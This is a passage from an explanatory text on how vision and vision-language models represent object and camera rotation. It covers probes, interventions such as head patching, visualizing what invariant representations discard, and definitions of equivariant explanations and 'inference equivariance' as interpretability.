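where D is how much mirroring changes the robot's turn, Δ is how much copying the part changes it, and the sums run over all the pushes. Suppose mirroring changes the turn by 10° in one case and −20° in another, and copying one part changes it by 1° and −0.5°. Then M = (1 + 0.5)/30 = 5%.

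The direction that the probe read accounted for only a few percent of the effect, so the models made little use of it. The information would have been useful, though, because a simple controller given the true direction found the person again more often than one that guessed, for all three models on all three datasets. After a small amount of extra training, one of the models corrected the rotation more often. These were camera rotations, so the results don't show how such models use the pose of an object.

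*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found a similar gap for objects. It tested whether vision-language models can judge how far an object has turned between two pictures. Linear probes on the models' internal features were often more accurate than the models' own answers. For coarse angles, the largest gap ranged from 23.5 to 40.8 points across the three models. This suggests that the models fail to use information present in their features, but only an intervention could confirm it.

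A network may also discard a pose code before the output. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) found that pose information was strongest in intermediate layers and often missing from the final features. A tester who finds a pose code in one layer should therefore trace it through the later layers.

Interventions can also target individual components. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reverses the last rotation in a written description, then replaces one attention head's output with that head's output for the reversed version. If this shifts the model's output towards the answer for the reversed version, that head helps carry information about the direction of rotation.

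### Can a person read the code?

Even if a network uses a pose code, a person still has to work out what the code means. For an equivariant code, that means finding its reference frame and the rule that relates its numbers to angles. An explanation of an invariant representation, by contrast, has to include what the network has discarded.

Rombach and colleagues visualize the information that a representation discards. They train an autoencoder that keeps nearly everything about an image, then a second network that separates out what the representation lacks. They then hold the representation fixed and vary the rest to generate a series of images. If the images show the same mug in many orientations, the representation has discarded orientation but kept the mug's shape. If the mug's shape also varies, the representation has discarded more than pose. An invariance score can't distinguish these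 cases. However, the images also depend on how well the two added networks work.

### Invariant explanations and inference equivariance

Two other lines of research use the same terms in different ways. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) ask whether explanations of a model should themselves be invariant or equivariant. Suppose a heat map marks the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. If the classifier is invariant to rotation, the heat map should turn with the image. For a heat map based on gradients, this follows from differentiating f(gx) = f(x), which gives

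∇f(gx) = g∇f(x)

when g preserves lengths. An explanation that breaks this rule is unreliable, but following it doesn't make an explanation good. A heat map that marks every pixel equally also turns perfectly with the image.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability itself as "inference equivariance". A model m is interpretable to a person if

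τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)),

where τ translates the model's variables into human terms and h is the person's own reasoning. Translating the model's answer must give the same result as translating the input and letting the person work out the answer. For example, a model might predict from a digit's features whether it is even, and a person who knows what the features mean should reach the same conclusion.

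This equation resembles the definition of equivariance, but it involves no rotation or other transformation of the object. A model can satisfy it without any rotation symmetry, and a model that is perfectly equivariant to pose can fail it if nobody can predict its answers. A translation that reduced everything to one word could satisfy the equation trivially, but Barbiero and colleagues exclude this by also requiring translations to preserve concepts.

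Checking the equation for every possible input is rarely feasible. Even at 10 × 10 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images. Barbiero and colleagues propose checking a small set of concepts instead, such as "red", provided that these contain all the information relevant to the task.
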